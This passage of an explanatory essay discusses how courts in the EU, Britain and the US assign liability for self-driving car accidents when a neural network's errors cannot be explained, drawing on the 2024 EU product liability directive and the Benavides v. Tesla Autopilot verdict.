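Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger's *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* starts from what a claimant has to prove. In a case against a manufacturer, the claimant must prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm. Evidence of a defect could be a failed sensor, or training that did not suit the conditions the car was used in. A court may also want to know how often cars across the fleet fail. In a case against a user, the court needs to know what the user was told about the system and whether the user could have overridden it. Buiten and colleagues call these explanations "second-order" because they concern what earlier explanations contained. A manual or a recording of the dashboard display can supply them without any analysis of the network.

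### How the law can decide without the inner cause

Buiten and colleagues conclude that a court may not always need a detailed understanding of what happened in order to assign liability. How much it needs to understand depends on the legal rule.

Proving negligence requires the most explanation. Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues (2024), in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*, illustrate this with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. She argued that the manufacturer had left bottles where snails could get into them. If the factory had been spotless and its precautions sound, a negligence claim would have failed, even though she would have been just as ill. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent of conditions in the factory is how developers collected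 data, trained the network and tested it. A claimant who has to prove negligence therefore needs much of the answer to question 4.

Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the manufacturer was. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not how the defect arose. Some countries also make the user or keeper of a motor vehicle strictly liable. The claimant then needs to prove only the harm and its cause, so question 1 may be the only one that matters.

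A court can also compare the car with a human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the dusk accident, the court could compare the software with two hypothetical drivers who had the same brakes.

| Driver | Speed | Braking begins after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 km/h | 1.5 s | Hits her at 24 km/h |
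| Human with faster reactions | 50 km/h | 1.2 s | Stops 1.3 m short of her |
| Human driving more slowly | 40 km/h | 1.5 s | Stops 5.6 m short of her |

The case would then depend on how quickly a careful driver reacts, and on whether such a driver would slow down when passing parked vans at dusk. Experts on human driving can answer both questions without knowing anything about neural networks. The software's 1.5 seconds may even be normal for a person. In that case the car's speed could be easier to criticise than the detector, even though the detector delayed the braking.

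A British government policy paper held that self-driving cars need only be explainable enough for accountability, to a degree similar to human drivers. Pattinson and colleagues reply that the rules of evidence make this impossible, because explanations produced afterwards are only estimates of what a network did. That is a good objection to relying on heat maps, but courts seldom have a record of what went on in a human driver's brain either. They judge drivers mainly by speeds, distances, video and witnesses, and a self-driving car can supply most of this evidence in better quality.

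### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly applies strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products from that day without cover until a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to cars already on the market, so courts will use both sets of rules for years. Robotaxis that a company builds for its own service also fall under the new directive, because it covers products first put into commercial use after the cut-off date.

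A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Two articles make proof easier when the manufacturer holds the evidence or when the evidence is too technical for the claimant.

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. Otherwise, a company could respond to a request about a neural network with a billion unlabelled numbers and claim to have disclosed everything.

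Article 10 contains the presumptions. The court must presume a defect if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut all these presumptions.

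### The dusk accident under the directive

Suppose the woman in the dusk accident survives and sues the manufacturer, and nobody can explain why the car braked so late. Her medical records prove the damage. To make her claim plausible, she could present a witness and the car's record showing that the software was driving. She then asks for the camera images, object lists, brake commands and reports of similar errors.

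If the manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose them, the court presumes a defect, so the woman can move past question 2 even though it hasn't been answered.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer hands everything over. The log shows a post where the images show a woman, so she can prove that the detector was wrong for 1.4 seconds. Whether that is an obvious malfunction is debatable. Swerving off an empty, straight road would clearly be one, but inattentive people also brake half a second too late. She would be safer relying on the presumption for complex cases. Nobody can explain why the network returned "post", so she has a good argument that proof is excessively difficult. She would still have to show that a defect is likely, for instance with tests in which the detector repeatedly misses people in dark coats.

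In this case she needs little help with causation, because with the same brakes the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.21 seconds earlier. A missing answer to question 3 therefore does not defeat her claim and may help it.

The manufacturer could reply that nobody could have known about the weakness. The directive allows this defence only if the manufacturer proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at launch or while it still controlled the product. If a test with dark coats at dusk would have exposed the detector's error, the manufacturer cannot rely on this defence just because the network is too opaque to explain why the error occurs. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a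 product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

The manufacturer would have a better argument if the woman had stepped out without looking, because a court may then reduce its liability to reflect her own fault. Releasing a better detector after the accident would not by itself make the earlier version defective, but the court must take a recall into account.

In the same notes, the fleet argument works in the claimant's favour. If a court has already found a product defective, another court should be able to treat products from the same series as defective without examining each one. The passage is about products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so it is unclear whether courts will apply it to cars. If they do, one well-documented accident could spare later victims most of the work of proving a defect.

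### Insurers and inspectors in Britain

Britain handles compensation differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The injured person needs an answer to question 1, and the insurer takes on the harder questions. This division is sensible because an insurer handles many such accidents and can afford experts.

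Pattinson and colleagues show how a claim under the scheme could still end in court. In their invented case, a man is reading a book while his car drives itself in the rain. The car slows but hits a bollard 10 metres before some roadworks, without warning him. Because the manual says not to use the system in roadworks, the insurer holds him 80 per cent responsible, which would reduce a £10,000 claim to £2,000. Pattinson and colleagues think he would probably win, since the car allowed him to look away from the road and never prompted him to take over. But he would first have to sue, and he might have to prove that the car was driving itself.

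If a claimant also has to prove that the car drove less safely than a careful person would, he may need data that no law requires the manufacturer to keep. The manufacturer may argue that the data are lost, commercially sensitive or too costly to produce. Its engineers may be the only people who understand the system well enough to testify about it.

Two features of English evidence law could make this worse. Pattinson and colleagues compare explanations produced after the event to hearsay, because they are not based on direct knowledge of what the network did. The comparison fits a heat map or a written rationale, but it undervalues a replay whose outputs match the log, because the other side's expert can repeat the replay. Courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In the Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon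 made it look as if people running local branches had stolen money or been negligent, and they had great difficulty proving otherwise. An injured person could have the same difficulty challenging a car's log.

Pattinson and colleagues suggest presuming that an automated vehicle is responsible for any crash it is involved in. If the crash was unavoidable, the manufacturer could easily rebut this presumption with data it already has. They acknowledge that the cost might deter companies from launching such cars in Britain. They also argue that the country's existing product liability law does not cover AI because the law defines products as goods or electricity. This is less clear for software built into a car, since the car is a product.

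The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for statutory inspectors, who investigate incidents to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. An insurer could then pay compensation before there is a full explanation, and the search for one could continue afterwards.

### Two laws with less reach than their reputation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, which people often cite in debates about explainable AI, give the victim of a car accident little help.

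The GDPR gives people a right to information about automated decisions based on their personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which concerned an automated credit check. According to Samek and Schmid's summary of the judgment, a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that led to a particular result. The right is meant for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a contract. A lawyer could argue that a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian is such a decision, but this would be a very broad reading of the rule. Even if the argument succeeded, a description of how the detector generally works would not establish why it failed at dusk.

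The AI Act has detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that most of these apply to cars only through further acts under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts such acts. Until then, manufacturers of approved cars do not have to meet them directly.

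It is also unclear which parts of a car the requirements would cover. They apply to AI systems that are "safety components". In EU law on machinery, a safety component is an extra part that the machine could run without, such as an emergency stop. Fernández Llorca and colleagues say this definition does not suit automated cars, because almost every part that matters for safety is also needed for driving. The machinery definition would exclude a pedestrian detector, though its failure can kill. The AI Act's own definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people, so the detector should qualify. Fernández Llorca and colleagues still want lawmakers to specify which systems count.

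Even the transparency duty for high-risk systems would not guarantee an explanation of a particular accident. It requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its operators to interpret its output and use it properly, which would help a robotaxi company more than a pedestrian.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida shows how much can depend on access to data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

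The Benavides family and Angulo sued Tesla and accused it of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla had repeatedly denied having them. The plaintiffs then hired a forensic data expert, who recovered the evidence. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there.

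Whether this was concealment or an error, the plaintiffs could not have shown the jury what the car had recorded without the expert. No method for explaining neural networks would have helped, because all such methods need an input.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly, had not warned drivers adequately, and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. Their arguments concern question 4, but only as it applies to design decisions that people had made and could be asked about in court. The jury did not need to know how a network had processed the images of the SUV.

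In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded Angulo $23.1 million in compensation and the Benavides estate $19.5 million. Punitive damages of $200 million brought the total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

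Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. An association of insurers joined its brief.

Others object mainly to the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weak by itself, because a company can deserve punishment for its third of the responsibility. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general wants the court to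 overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. This limit would reduce them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

Few such cases reach a verdict. Tesla has usually settled before trial, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) ("Tesla Settles Lawsuit over Fatal 2023 Autopilot Crash, Avoiding Jury Trial"). In the crash behind that lawsuit, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine in California at about 70 mph, killing the driver and seriously injuring the driver's brother. The settlement terms are confidential. A settlement can be adequate for an injured person who needs money, but regulators, other manufacturers and later victims may learn nothing from it.

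The new European directive would have helped plaintiffs like the Benavides family, because its presumption for withheld evidence can spare a claimant from hiring an expert to recover the files. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has. If a company says the data do not exist, the claimant first has to show that they do, or that the company was legally required to keep them. Rules on what a car must record therefore affect whether a court can apply the presumption.
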